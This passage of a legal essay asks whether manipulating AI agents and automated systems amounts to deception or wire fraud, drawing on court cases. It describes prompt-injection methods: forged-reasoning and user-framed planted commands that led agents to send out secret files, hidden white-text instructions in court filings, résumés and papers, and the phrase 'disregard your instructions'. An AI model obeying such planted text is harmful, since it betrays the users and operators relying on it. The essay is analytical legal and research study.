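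On a less demanding view, a system is deceived if it holds a false representation and acts on it. The High Court came close to this view in a civil case, *Renault v Fleetpro*. Renault offered discounts to members of a pilots' association and their immediate families through a company called Fleetpro. SCL's *Lying to the Computer* (2007) recounts that Fleetpro placed orders for 217 cars over ten months, far more than Renault expected. Renault alleged abuse of the scheme and sued for deceit, although the orders had gone into its computer system. The judge held that a person can commit deceit by lying to a machine. He reasoned that a company can set up a machine to handle an order one way if it receives certain information and another way if it receives the truth. According to Out-Law's *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court*, Renault still lost because it had made a profit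 on the cars.

This view explains why the false story feels like fraud and the nonsense string does not. The agent pays $150 because the customer claims that the parcel is lost, and it would presumably not have paid if the customer had admitted that the parcel had arrived. The nonsense string gives the agent no false fact to act on. The main objection is that the view includes too much. A thermostat represents a room's temperature and acts on it, and holding an ice cube against it makes that representation false, but few people would call this lying to the thermostat. The judge's reasoning suggests that the falsehood has to concern something the owner set the machine up to take into account, and that the person has to supply it as information. The lost-parcel story meets both conditions, while the foreign coin probably meets the first and only loosely meets the second.

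The remaining view is that the person behind the machine is always the one deceived. Only one of the 28 responses that the Law Commission received on creating a theft-like offence disagreed with the idea. It came from the civil-liberties group Liberty, which argued that the existing law was adequate because there is nearly always a human being who is deceived. The Commission replied that this was no longer true, and it is even less true of a shop whose agent pays refunds overnight without anyone looking at them. A defender of Liberty's view could say that the shopkeeper generally expects people who receive refunds to be entitled to them, and that each lie makes this expectation false. This belief has rather little content, but no less than the shop assistant's belief about the credit card. The view also has the advantage of avoiding every question about what happens inside the model.

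### The role-confusion study

Of the three views, only the second can be partly tested, because it depends on what a model represents when someone lies to it. In the most relevant experiment, Ye and colleagues asked whether a model that obeys planted text represents that text as coming from an outsider or from someone it is supposed to obey.

A language model computes a long list of numbers for each token it processes, and researchers can look for information in these numbers. Ye and colleagues took ordinary web passages that contained no instructions and labeled each one in turn as a system prompt, a user's message, the model's private reasoning, its answer to the user, and the output of a tool, such as a web page it had opened. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify each passage's label from the numbers. Because the same passages appeared under every label, the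 probe could learn only what difference the labels made.

They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening. It gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the labels were correct, and 83% when the labels were removed. When the researchers labeled the whole conversation as the user's words, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as a user's message. In a test of 200 real conversations on four models, messages written by people scored between 76% and 88% as user text even when they were labeled as tool output. The researchers had trained the probe only on labels, but it followed the style of the text. This suggests that these models encode labels and style in much the same way, and that style usually outweighs the label when the two conflict.

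The researchers then tested whether this affects what agents do. They asked an agent to summarize web pages in which they had planted a command to send a secret file to an outsider. They surrounded the same command with 212 different framings, some of which falsely attributed it to the user. In 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time in the group where the command scored lowest as user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it scored highest. Framings that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by this score.

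In another experiment, the planted text imitated the model's own reasoning. Without it, six models complied with at most 4% of a standard set of 313 harmful requests. With it, they complied with about 60% on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to over 80%. Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). But when the researchers kept the arguments and removed the imitated style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

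The last result is the best evidence that the confusion causes the failures, because the researchers changed the style and kept the argument the same. The probe results may not apply to the largest models, since the four that the team probed had between 20 and 120 billion parameters. The six models in the reasoning experiment date from 2025, so its success rates are probably a poor guide to the newest agents. Ye and colleagues also write that their probe shows what a model "believes" about whether it is reasoning. "Believes" is shorthand here, since the probe measures a pattern of numbers that predicts behavior. Someone who holds the traditional view of deception could accept every result and still deny that the model believed anything.

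### Impersonation or malfunction?

An agent may obey a planted command because it has registered the command as its user's. This is arguably impersonation, because the trick has the same structure as one played on a person. The outsider pretends to be the user, the agent's internal state comes to match the pretense, and the agent obeys more often when the match is closer. A help-desk worker who resets a password because the caller sounds like an employee makes much the same mistake. If a court accepted the second view of deception, a probe might supply something like the evidence that *Laverty* required, at least where investigators can access the model's internals.

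The software had correctly labeled where the command came from, and the agent's developers had trained it to give that label priority. An engineer would call its failure to do so a defect. But a worker who ignores the words "external call" on her telephone is also at fault, and the caller has still deceived her. The same event can be a defect from the developer's point of view and a deception from the victim's, so calling it a malfunction doesn't by itself settle whether there was deception.

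The forged reasoning is a better example of malfunction. A stranger can pose as my manager but not as my own train of thought, and if he could put thoughts into my head, that would be closer to drugging or hypnosis than to lying. The absurd justifications also suggest malfunction. People usually believe a story only if it makes some sense, but these models acted on reasons that no clerk would have accepted. This looks more like tampering with how the agent decides than giving it a false premise. Section 263a covers tampering as unauthorized influence and false premises as incorrect data, while section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006* covers only false premises.

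The study is most relevant to the hidden email, where text from an outsider passes for the worker's own request. It is less relevant to the false manager, who types into the chat as a user. The agent may correctly register every word as a user's message, because his lie is about who that user is in the outside world, which no label could have shown. If so, the agent has processed the conversation properly and accepted a false statement, as it does with the lost parcel, so his case is closer to ordinary deception than the hidden email is. The nonsense string is the least like deception. The study did not test such strings, but they have no meaning for the agent to get wrong, and a customer who uses one seems to have made the agent malfunction without telling it anything.

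## What counts as a false statement to an automated system?

A customer who gets a refund by entering a nonsense string hasn't told the agent anything. In the United States, that may be a better defense against a fraud charge than the agent's lack of a mind. In recent cases about money or information taken from automated systems, American judges have asked whether the person told the system something false and, in the newest case, whether the falsehood changed what the system did. They have shown little interest in whether software can hold beliefs.

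### Wire fraud and materiality

The most likely federal charge is wire fraud, under 18 U.S.C. § 1343. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant took part in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, intended to defraud, and used an interstate electronic communication to carry out the scheme. Messages to a shop's website will usually meet the last requirement. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that property includes a company's confidential information, in the case of a Wall Street Journal reporter who leaked the contents of his column before publication. The file in the hidden email case can therefore count as property, although it usually would not under English fraud law.

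The deception must also be material. The statute does not use that word, but the Supreme Court read the requirement into it in *Neder v. United States* (1999). A false statement is material if it tends to influence, or could influence, the decision it is aimed at. The Court added that prosecutors don't have to prove anyone relied on the lie or lost money because of it. A customer who falsely tells a refund agent that his parcel never arrived may therefore be guilty even if the agent refuses the refund.

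In May 2025 the Court went further in *Kousisis v. United States*. Kousisis managed projects for a painting company that won contracts to restore two Philadelphia landmarks. Pennsylvania's transportation department required the company to buy some supplies from a disadvantaged business. The company said it would, but the business it named only passed invoices along. The painting was satisfactory, and Kousisis argued that the state had got what it paid for. The Court upheld his conviction without dissent, holding that a person who uses a material lie to get someone's money can be guilty of fraud even if he never meant to leave the victim worse off.

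The shop loses money in all four refund cases, so *Kousisis* changes little there. It matters more when an agent sells things. If someone lies to a shop's agent to get round a limit of one games console per customer, they could be guilty of wire fraud even if they pay full price for the second console, provided the lie was material.

Because prosecutors need not prove loss, materiality is the main requirement that keeps petty lies out of federal court. The justices have not settled how demanding it is, and Kousisis had not contested it. They could apply the *Neder* test or a stricter one, under which the lie must concern the essence of the bargain. Justice Thomas wrote separately that he doubted whether the rule about disadvantaged businesses had been material.

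*Neder* also quoted an influential summary of American tort law, under which a fact is material if a reasonable person would think it important, or if the speaker knows that his listener does. The second test helps in cases against people who lie to AI agents, because models sometimes act on absurd reasons. If a customer falsely says that his refund limit lapses at full moon because he knows the agent will act on it, the lie is material even though no reasonable clerk would care about the claim.

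### Borrowing from Mango Markets

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million in cryptocurrency from Mango Markets, a trading platform that ran as software on a blockchain. Users could deposit assets as collateral and borrow other users' assets. The software checked the market value of a user's holdings and calculated how much the user could borrow, without an employee approving the loan.

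Eisenberg opened two accounts and put about $5 million into each. One account then sold the other about 480 million contracts whose value followed the price of MNGO, Mango's own token, which was trading at about four cents. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on the exchanges from which Mango took its price. Few people traded the token, so his purchases pushed the price up more than tenfold in under an hour. Every extra cent added nearly $5 million to the paper value of the contracts in the buying account. At 50 cents, that account had a paper gain of more than $200 million, and the software let him borrow against it. The selling account had lost as much, but he could abandon it. Once he had withdrawn the $110 million, the price collapsed, and the contracts no longer covered what he had taken.

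A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. The judge also acquitted him of wire fraud, finding no evidence of a false statement.

Prosecutors argued that by pressing a button marked "borrow", Eisenberg had falsely implied that he would repay the money, and that he had also falsely implied that his collateral was worth something. Subramanian rejected both arguments, as quoted in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. The platform had no terms of service, and he saw no evidence that using the function committed anyone to repay. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" he wrote, and the developers could have labeled the button "access collateral"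 instead. The platform had measured the collateral's value automatically, "so he didn't represent anything untrue".

The collateral ruling is the more persuasive of the two. Mango's software read the real market price at that moment, which Eisenberg had moved with real purchases. Prosecutors can call such a price artificial, and laws against market manipulation exist for that purpose, but Eisenberg did not misstate the price to Mango.

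The repayment ruling is more open to attack. Federal law has treated a promise that the speaker never means to keep as fraud since the nineteenth century, so the case depends on whether pressing the button was a promise. In their brief of December 22, 2025, prosecutors argue that the plain meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They add that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and to keep a measure called the health ratio above zero until they had repaid the loan. They also say that a false promise can be fraud without a signed contract. A defender of the ruling could answer that the guide only described how the software treats an account whose collateral runs short. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, does not appear to have ruled on the appeal.

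WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) places the acquittal in a wider pattern. A trader who manipulates an open market purely by trading makes no statement that could be false, so prosecutors have tried to treat the trades themselves as implicit misrepresentations. The law firm cites three recent decisions that show how hard this is. Someone who manipulates an AI agent, by contrast, does almost everything in words.

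### Two fields full of zeros

The second case did involve false data. In April 2023 Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who had studied at MIT, took about $25 million from automated traders on Ethereum, another blockchain, in roughly 12 seconds.

These traders were bots that carried out sandwich attacks. A sandwich bot looks for someone else's pending order to buy a token, buys the same token just before that order goes through, and sells just after the order has pushed up the price. The other buyer pays more than he would have without the bot.

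To turn this against the bots, the brothers needed to see the bots' trades in time to rearrange them, and Ethereum's software was meant to prevent that. Computers called validators take turns adding a block of transactions to the chain. Many of them use a program called MEV-Boost, which lets specialists put the transactions in order. A go-between called a relay holds the block and shows the validator only the header, a kind of summary. The relay reveals the contents only after the validator signs the header, which commits the validator to that block.

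*Why the Falsified Fields Didn't Matter* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how the brothers placed eight bait transactions and the bots arranged their trades around them. The brothers' validator then signed a header with zeros in two important fields. The relay released the contents without checking those fields, and the brothers swapped in their own transactions. In one exchange that prosecutors showed at trial, a bot gave up $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

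The brothers used the zeros to make the signed block invalid. The Ethereum network therefore rejected it when the relay tried to publish it, and the brothers' own block could take its place.

Prosecutors charged wire fraud, conspiracy to commit it and conspiracy to launder the proceeds. In their *Defendants’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), the brothers asked Judge Jessica Clarke to dismiss the case. She refused in July 2025, finding that the indictment explained well enough what the misrepresentations were and why they mattered. At trial the prosecution argued that the signed header was a lie to the relay, and that anyone who runs a validator implicitly presents himself as an "honest validator", the term in Ethereum's technical specifications for one that follows the protocol. The second theory is weaker because a specification is a set of instructions for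 programmers on how the software should behave, and a person does not obviously vouch for himself by connecting a computer to the network.

After a three-week trial, the jury deliberated for three days without reaching a verdict, and Clarke declared a mistrial (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025). The brothers then asked her to acquit them, with support from the DeFi Education Fund (2025), an industry group. She acquitted them on November 16, 2026.

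According to Chowdhary, Clarke found that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient" and so were not material. The relay would have released the contents in the same way if the fields had been correct. She accepted that the scheme might have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost but did not think this was enough for fraud. She also described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", which leaves little room for an implied promise of honesty.

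Press accounts differ on her reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, she found that the brothers had not lied at all. A court that finds no lie never considers materiality, but the sentence Chowdhary quotes about the recipient's behavior suggests that materiality was her reason, at least for the header.

Chowdhary sums up that reasoning as a rule that a lie nobody relies on cannot be material. This is slightly too broad. A loan officer who knows that an applicant is lying about his income won't rely on the lie, but *Neder* requires only that it be the kind of lie that could have influenced her. With conventional software, there is much less difference between what did influence it and what could have. If a program never reads a field, nothing written there can influence it. The only software that did read the zeros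 was the Ethereum network's, and it rejected the block.

The brothers' acquittal is final, but Eisenberg's may not be. An appeals court that sides with the government against Eisenberg can restore the jury's guilty verdict. The Peraire-Bueno jury never reached a verdict, so overturning the brothers' acquittal would require a second trial, and the Constitution bars trying a person twice for the same offense.

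Neither judge held that everything the code allows is lawful. Clarke said expressly that she was not deciding whether the brothers had behaved rightly, or whether they had committed a crime prosecutors had not charged.

### Masquerade or malfunction

Before either of those cases, an appeals court had considered the case of a thief who got his information by hacking. In October 2007 Oleksandr Dorozhko, a Ukrainian, opened a trading account with $42,500. A few days later a hacker spent a morning trying to break into a server that held IMS Health's unpublished results, and succeeded at 2:15 p.m. Within 40 minutes Dorozhko began spending nearly all his money on options that would pay off if IMS shares fell sharply within days. The results were bad, the shares dropped about 28%, and by the next morning he had made $286,456.59.

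The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that Dorozhko was the hacker and sued him under a statute that forbids deceptive devices in securities trading. The trial judge thought hacking could be deceptive only if the hacker had broken a duty of loyalty to someone. The appeals court disagreed. Cabranes (2009) explained for the court in *SEC v. Dorozhko* that silence is deceptive only when a person has a duty to speak, but everyone in commerce has a duty not to mislead.

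The SEC had borrowed a distinction from Kerr's *Cybercrime's Scope* between hackers who pretend to be another user and hackers who exploit a weakness in a program so that it malfunctions and gives them greater privileges. Cabranes wrote that misrepresenting one's identity to get information that is off limits, and then stealing it, is "plainly deceptive". He was unsure whether exploiting a weakness in code was deceptive "rather than being mere theft". The court sent the case back to find out which Dorozhko had done. The SEC won an unopposed judgment in 2010, so nobody argued the question.

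The opinion concerns securities law, and its distinction is more a suggestion than a ruling, but it helps with AI agents in two ways. Cabranes adopted the ordinary meaning of deception, which earlier decisions of his court had described as giving the victim a false impression, and he applied it to a server without asking whether a server can have impressions. His distinction also helps sort the five test cases, because the customer who poses as the manager masquerades as another person, while the customer with the nonsense string exploits a weakness that makes the program malfunction.

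With a language model, the line between masquerading as someone and exploiting a weakness can blur, because the weakness may lie in how the model works out who is speaking. If the manipulator chose the words in order to be mistaken for someone else, it seems better to treat them as a masquerade, since every successful impostor exploits some weakness in how the victim checks identities.

### Commands and assertions

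Together, the three decisions suggest a two-part test. The manipulator must have conveyed something false to the system, by words or conduct, and the falsehood must have been capable of affecting what the system did. Much of what people type to AI agents fails the first part because it is neither true nor false.

| What the manipulator writes | Can it be false? | Is it false here? |
|---|---|---|
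| The parcel never arrived | Yes | Yes |
| I am the manager | Yes | Yes |
| Disregard your instructions | No | Only if it implies something false |
| A command made to look like the operator's | The command can't, but the claim about its source can | Yes |
| A plea for $900 supported by true facts | The facts can, but the plea can't | No |
| A nonsense string | No | No |

An assertion is false if things are not as it describes. A command such as "Disregard your instructions" may be rude or unwise, but it cannot be false, because it tells the listener what to do rather than how things are.

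The Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Williams v. United States* (1982). Williams, a Louisiana bank president, wrote checks between accounts at two banks without the money to cover them, and prosecutors charged him with making false statements to a bank. The Court overturned his convictions because a check is an instruction to a bank to pay someone and contains no statement of fact. The majority rejected the government's argument that whoever writes a check implies that he has the money, and said that under this theory almost anyone who knowingly writes a bad check would be a federal criminal.

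A manipulator who only gives commands could cite *Williams*, but the case would not settle the matter because it interpreted a statute about false statements, whereas the wire fraud statute covers schemes to defraud. In 1984 Congress passed a bank fraud law modeled on the wire fraud statute, and courts have used it to convict people who run schemes like Williams's. They reason that the scheme as a whole gives a bank the false impression that an account holds money. So a prosecutor of someone who only gave an agent orders would have to identify the false impression that the orders created.

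The obvious candidate is a false impression of authority. In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle argued that a person who gives an order, unlike one who makes a request, implies that he has authority over the listener. On this view, a customer who orders a refund agent to disregard its instructions falsely implies that he is entitled to do so. The argument fits AI agents fairly well because developers train models to rank the people who address them. An order that overrides the system prompt may succeed because the model ranked the speaker too high.

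But people often use the imperative without claiming any rank. A shopper who says "give me my money back" is not posing as the clerk's employer. If he says "forget what your boss told you", he acknowledges that the boss is someone else. Likewise, a customer who types a bare command into the shop's chat has not disguised who is speaking, because the software labels everything he writes as coming from a user. A prosecutor would also have to show that he meant to create a false impression, and many people who try such commands only hope that the command will work.

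This reply fails when the manipulator makes his command look like someone else's. If he formats it like a system prompt, or writes it as though the user had typed it, he misrepresents who wrote it even if he never states who did. A forged letterhead deceives in the same way, as does a turned-back odometer, which misleads a car's buyer although the seller never mentions the mileage. In the role-confusion experiments, an agent was far more likely to obey a planted command that looked like the user's words. Such a disguise is false, and it is material because it affects whether the agent obeys.

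The hidden email case therefore depends on the wording, as it does under English law. If the invisible text is a bare command, prosecutors would have to look for a false impression elsewhere. That could lead to odd results, because two outsiders might steal the same file by the same route, but only one whose hidden text made a false claim would have lied to the assistant.

The hard bargainer is safe from a fraud claim as long as his statements are true and complete. A customer who only repeats that he is disappointed and would like $900 has not misled anyone. But a true statement can still be fraudulent if leaving something out makes it misleading. Suppose a customer refuses to answer the door, so the courier records a failed delivery, and he then tells the refund agent only that the tracking page shows his parcel as undelivered. His statement is true, but it gives the agent a false picture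 of why he has no parcel, and a court could call it a half-truth.

### When a lie makes no difference to a language model

The relay in the Peraire-Bueno case ignored two fields, but a language model processes every word of a conversation, and any of them, even the greeting, may shift its answer slightly. If the test were only whether a statement could influence the recipient, every false statement typed to an agent would be material. Courts will need a stricter test, such as whether the lie concerned a matter the agent was supposed to weigh, or whether it made the agent's answer significantly more likely.

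Investigators can measure the odds by replaying the conversation many times, with and without the claim, which they could never do with a human clerk. If a refund agent pays $900 in 80 of 100 runs when the customer says he is the manager, and in 5 of 100 when he doesn't, the claim plainly mattered. If the agent pays in 80 runs either way, because it gives in to anyone who persists, the claim is much more like the zeros in the header, as the defense would argue. These tests require the same version of the model and the same surrounding software, which the operator may have replaced by the time of the trial.

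The design of the shop's software also affects the answer. If the software approves refunds based only on the courier's records, a customer's lie about his parcel has no more effect than the relay's unread fields. He might still be guilty, since he can scheme to deceive an agent without knowing how it works, but his lawyer could cite *Peraire-Bueno*. If the agent asks the customer what happened and bases its decision on his reply, the lie is material under any version of the test.

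### From open protocols to a shop's agent

Much of the reasoning in the two cryptocurrency cases depended on the setting. Mango had no terms of service and Clarke found that Ethereum had no terms of use, so the judges had little basis for inferring a promise. A shop has a refund policy, and its customers understand without reading it that refunds are for people with a complaint about their purchase. Traders on Ethereum expect one another to exploit every advantage, but most shops don't expect that of their customers, and consumer law isn't based on that assumption.

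A shop's agent also relies on what people tell it. Mango measured Eisenberg's collateral without asking him anything. The refund agent can't see whether a parcel is on the customer's doorstep, so it has to ask, and the customer's answer is an explicit statement of fact. Prosecutors would not need to argue that clicking a button implied a claim. The acquittals therefore offer little support to a customer who lies about his parcel or pretends to be the manager.

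The rulings better support customers who say nothing false. Both judges insisted that exploiting a flaw is not wire fraud without a material misrepresentation. That requirement comes from the statute, so it applies to shops as well as blockchains. The nonsense string exploits a flaw, and so, in a looser sense, does hard bargaining with an agent that gives in too easily. A shop could reply that, unlike Mango, it has terms. If those terms forbid tampering with the chat, a customer who does so breaches them, but a breach is not in itself a false statement.

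Both rulings came from trial judges in the same New York courthouse, and other courts don't have to follow them. Jurors may also disagree about such cases. Eisenberg's jury convicted him, and the Peraire-Bueno jury deadlocked.

The Second Circuit could considerably change what counts as a false statement when it decides Eisenberg's appeal. In their brief, according to DL News, prosecutors compare Mango's algorithm with the programs banks use to approve loan applications, and point out that people controlled the algorithm and could pause it. If the judges agree that pressing "borrow" implied a promise to repay, prosecutors will argue that asking a shop for a refund implies a belief that the shop owes one. By that reasoning, the customer with the nonsense string would have made a false statement, because he knows he is owed nothing. The hard bargainer could also have made one, unless he honestly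 thought he deserved the $900 or made it clear that he was asking for a favor.

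## When is the person behind the agent the one deceived?

A prosecutor can avoid arguing about whether software can be deceived by looking for a person who was. Liberty told the Law Commission that there is nearly always such a person. An AI agent works for somebody, and when a manipulator corrupts its work, the person who relies on that work may come to believe something false. On this theory, the agent is only a channel for the deception, like a letter or a telephone line.

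The theory is easiest to test when a document has two readers, an AI system that processes it and a person who uses the result. Litigants, job applicants and scientists have written text for the AI system and hidden it from the person.

### Hidden text in court filings

In *When Text Became a Weapon*, Lerer recounts how Elisandro Martins de Barros sued Renato Ribeiro de Lima in a labor court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, for employing him off the books for three years. His lawyers' petition included an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to answer the petition superficially and leave its documents unchallenged, regardless of any other commands. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for a Brazilian bar association, writes that the judge found the instruction while reviewing the file and changed the font color to reveal it. Zeller writes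 in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing* that the court's AI system, Galileu, flagged it.

On May 12, 2026, the judge ruled that the lawyers had meant to spoil the work of any AI tool used by the defendant or the court. He fined the two of them 10% of the amount claimed, about R$84,250 ($16,000), and reported them to the bar and to the regional labor court's disciplinary office. He relied on provisions of the civil procedure code that require good faith and punish affronts to the dignity of justice. The code normally leaves it to the bar to discipline lawyers, but he held that a lawyer who sabotages the judicial system loses that protection.

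The defendant never appeared, so no AI tool wrote a weak defense for him. The judge still held that the breach was complete once the lawyers filed a document containing the command. He set the fine at half the legal maximum, partly because no harm had resulted.

The first American decision of this kind appears to be *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, from August 6, 2026. Matthew Elliott was representing himself in a privacy and discrimination suit in Connecticut, and a clerk had denied his request for a default against the defendant. He filed a new motion with instructions in tiny white type for any AI model that reviewed it to agree with him and help reverse the denial. The court noticed that the filing had too much white space, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*.

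After the court warned him about concealed text, Elliott hid more in later filings, including a greeting and a link to a video. He said he had been auditing the court to see whether anyone read his filings, and that the later messages were jokes. Judge Walter Spader did not find this credible.

Connecticut had adopted a rule on generative AI only weeks earlier. But as Zeller notes in *First U.S. Court Sanctions a Litigant for Hiding AI Instructions*, the rule requires people to verify what their own AI tools produce and doesn't cover tampering with the input to someone else's tool. Spader relied instead on the duty of candor, the court's inherent authority over its proceedings and the good-faith certification that every filer makes. He let the case continue but withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically, so Elliott must bring paper copies to the clerk's office.

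Like the Brazilian judge, Spader punished an attempt. Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, and he had worked from a printed copy. He compared the hidden text to a "concealed falsehood", which is still improper even if the person it was meant to deceive never reads it.

Neither sanction was for fraud, and neither judge had to find that anyone had believed anything false. Litigants owe a court more honesty than customers owe a shop, so the rulings don't apply directly to the refund cases. However, CIJMG's *O Fenômeno do Prompt Oculto como Nova Modalidade de Litigância de Má-Fé* (2026), a note from court administrators to judges in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, calls hidden prompts a new and sophisticated form of procedural fraud. The courts of Acre, another state, endorsed the note in July through CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026), which treats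 the conduct as a crime only in serious cases.

The crime carries up to two years' detention. A person commits it by artificially altering the state of a place, a thing or a person while a case is pending, in order to mislead the judge or an expert. Sagin calls its use against hidden prompts controversial. Judges and experts are people, so a prosecutor would presumably have to show that the lawyers meant to mislead the judge through the judge's software. Liberty's argument depends on the same theory.

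### What the human reader gets wrong

A bare command cannot be false, so it is hard to say what lie someone tells by hiding one. Spader's opinion suggests an answer. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), that the integrity of a filing rests on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". Hidden text makes that premise false, whatever the text says.

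According to the summary of American tort law that the Supreme Court quoted in *Neder*, someone who deliberately prevents the other party to a transaction from learning an important fact is liable as if he had said that the fact did not exist. White type on a white page is a clear example of such concealment. A hidden command may therefore deceive the human reader even if it gives the machine no false information.

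The reader must also act on the mistake. Suppose a clerk had asked an AI tool to summarize Elliott's motion, the tool had followed the hidden text, and a judge had granted the motion because he believed the summary assessed the pages he could see. That would be ordinary deception of a person, carried out through a machine. When 404 Media uploaded the real motion to ChatGPT, the chatbot detected the hidden text, ignored it and ruled against Elliott.

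Concealment separates this from advocacy. Spader said that Elliott could have addressed the court's possible use of AI in plain, visible words, which his opponent could have answered. Visible writing can also sway an AI system. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. An editor who trusts those scores may make a worse decision, but the authors have hidden nothing from her.

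### Credentials and commands in résumés

In the résumé study that Bush and Gray cite, *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company. Their program searched for text too small or too pale to see, then used a language model to judge whether the applicant had meant to manipulate automated screening. The program flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%. From manual checks, the researchers estimated that 86% of its flags were correct.

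Fewer than one in ten of these contained instructions, such as an order to recommend the applicant. The others hid professional content such as skills and degrees, and some applicants copied requirements word for word from job advertisements. Applicants were hiding text before language models were used for screening. Between 2019 and 2023 the rate was already 0.6% to 0.8%, and the researchers think applicants were trying to fool keyword searches and other conventional software.

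A hidden false degree is the easiest case for the theory. The software puts the applicant's false degree into a profile or a score, and the recruiter invites him to an interview because of it. American tort law generally treats a lie told to an intermediary as a lie to the final recipient if the liar expects its substance to reach her and influence what she does, even if the intermediary doesn't believe it. The applicant probably hides the degree because a person who saw it might ask for the certificate.

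However, Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the hidden claims were false, and some may well be true. It would be harsh to accuse an applicant of fraud for hiding a list of programming languages she really knows. She has made the software count words the recruiter can't see, but she hasn't lied about her abilities, and a recruiter who finds her by searching for one of those languages gets an accurate result.

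A hidden instruction to rank the applicant highly contains no false claim about him either, but it misleads the recruiter more seriously. She consulted the software only to get its assessment, and she takes the high score for that assessment when in effect the applicant gave it to himself.

The study had no data on who was hired, so it is unknown how often this happens. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it. The advantage collapsed once many candidates did.

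### Instructions to AI reviewers

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden prompts in 17 research papers, most of them in computer science. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions, as Schneier relates in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*. Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review papers before accepting them, and the prompts could work only if some of those reviewers handed the job to a chatbot.

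In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv. Ten demanded only a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, two did both, and three supplied an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial faults to mention. In one experiment Lin cites, this kind of manipulation raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

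Some authors admitted the prompts were inappropriate. Others said they had set a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects that defense because a real trap would expose the reviewer without helping the author, for example by asking for a review of a different paper. Still, Lin classifies the prompts as a "questionable research practice", which is less serious than misconduct. This label doesn't require any assumption about intent, and the near-identical wording suggests many authors copied the idea from one another. Lin accepts that institutions might judge an author more severely if they could show that the author deceived someone and affected an editor's decision.

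The organizers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, took a harder line that summer. They called hiding a prompt to get a favorable review scientific misconduct, even though they had forbidden reviewers to write reviews with language models. They compared it to bribing a reviewer who is not supposed to accept bribes. Publishers' policies at the time mostly concerned reviewers. According to Lin, Elsevier banned AI in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it.

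The comparison with bribery answers the objection that a person who lets a machine do her reading has only herself to blame. A reviewer who pastes in a chatbot's report misleads the editor about who read the paper. The author also misleads the editor, about where the praise came from, and the reviewer's misconduct doesn't excuse his. Similarly, under American tort law, a deliberate liar usually can't escape liability by showing that his victim should have checked, unless she knew the statement was false or its falsity was obvious.

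### Does the agent's reliance count as the operator's?

Judges, recruiters and editors read what an AI system has produced before they make a decision, but a refund agent makes the payment itself. A customer who lies to the agent has deceived the shop only if the agent's acceptance of his story counts as reliance by the shop. The shop has to address this question if it sues him for deceit, but a prosecutor can often avoid it, because wire fraud and the English fraud offense do not require anyone to rely on the lie.

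Companies have no minds, so courts have long attributed their employees' beliefs to them. If a customer lies to a human clerk and the clerk pays, the law regards the employer as deceived because the clerk believed the lie while doing his job. The same reasoning can cover an AI agent only if the agent has beliefs to attribute. Even then, the rules for clerks would not apply if Desai and Riedl are right that AI agents are tools.

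Attribution could also hurt the shop, because courts attribute both a clerk's mistakes and his knowledge to his employer. Suppose the refund agent checks the courier's records, which show that the customer signed for the parcel, but pays him anyway because he insists it never came. If the agent's reliance on that claim is attributed to the shop, the customer will argue that the information the agent found should be too. The shop would then have known that the parcel had arrived, and could hardly have relied on his claim that it hadn't.

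A court can also look for the reliance earlier, when the operator set up the agent. The judge in *Renault v Fleetpro* reasoned roughly this way, focusing on how a company arranges for its machine to treat different information. Singapore's highest court did something similar in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case about mistake, not deceit. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs had swapped ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side knew the other was mistaken, the majority asked what that side's programmer had known, because the programs could only do what they were programmed to do.

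On this view, a shopkeeper relies on his customers' honesty when he instructs an agent to refund lost parcels on the customer's word. He has decided in advance to pay people who report a lost parcel, assuming that most of them will be telling the truth. A customer who lies about his parcel exploits that decision, even if the shopkeeper was asleep when the money went out. The instruction makes the shopkeeper's general expectation of honesty more concrete by tying it to something he did.

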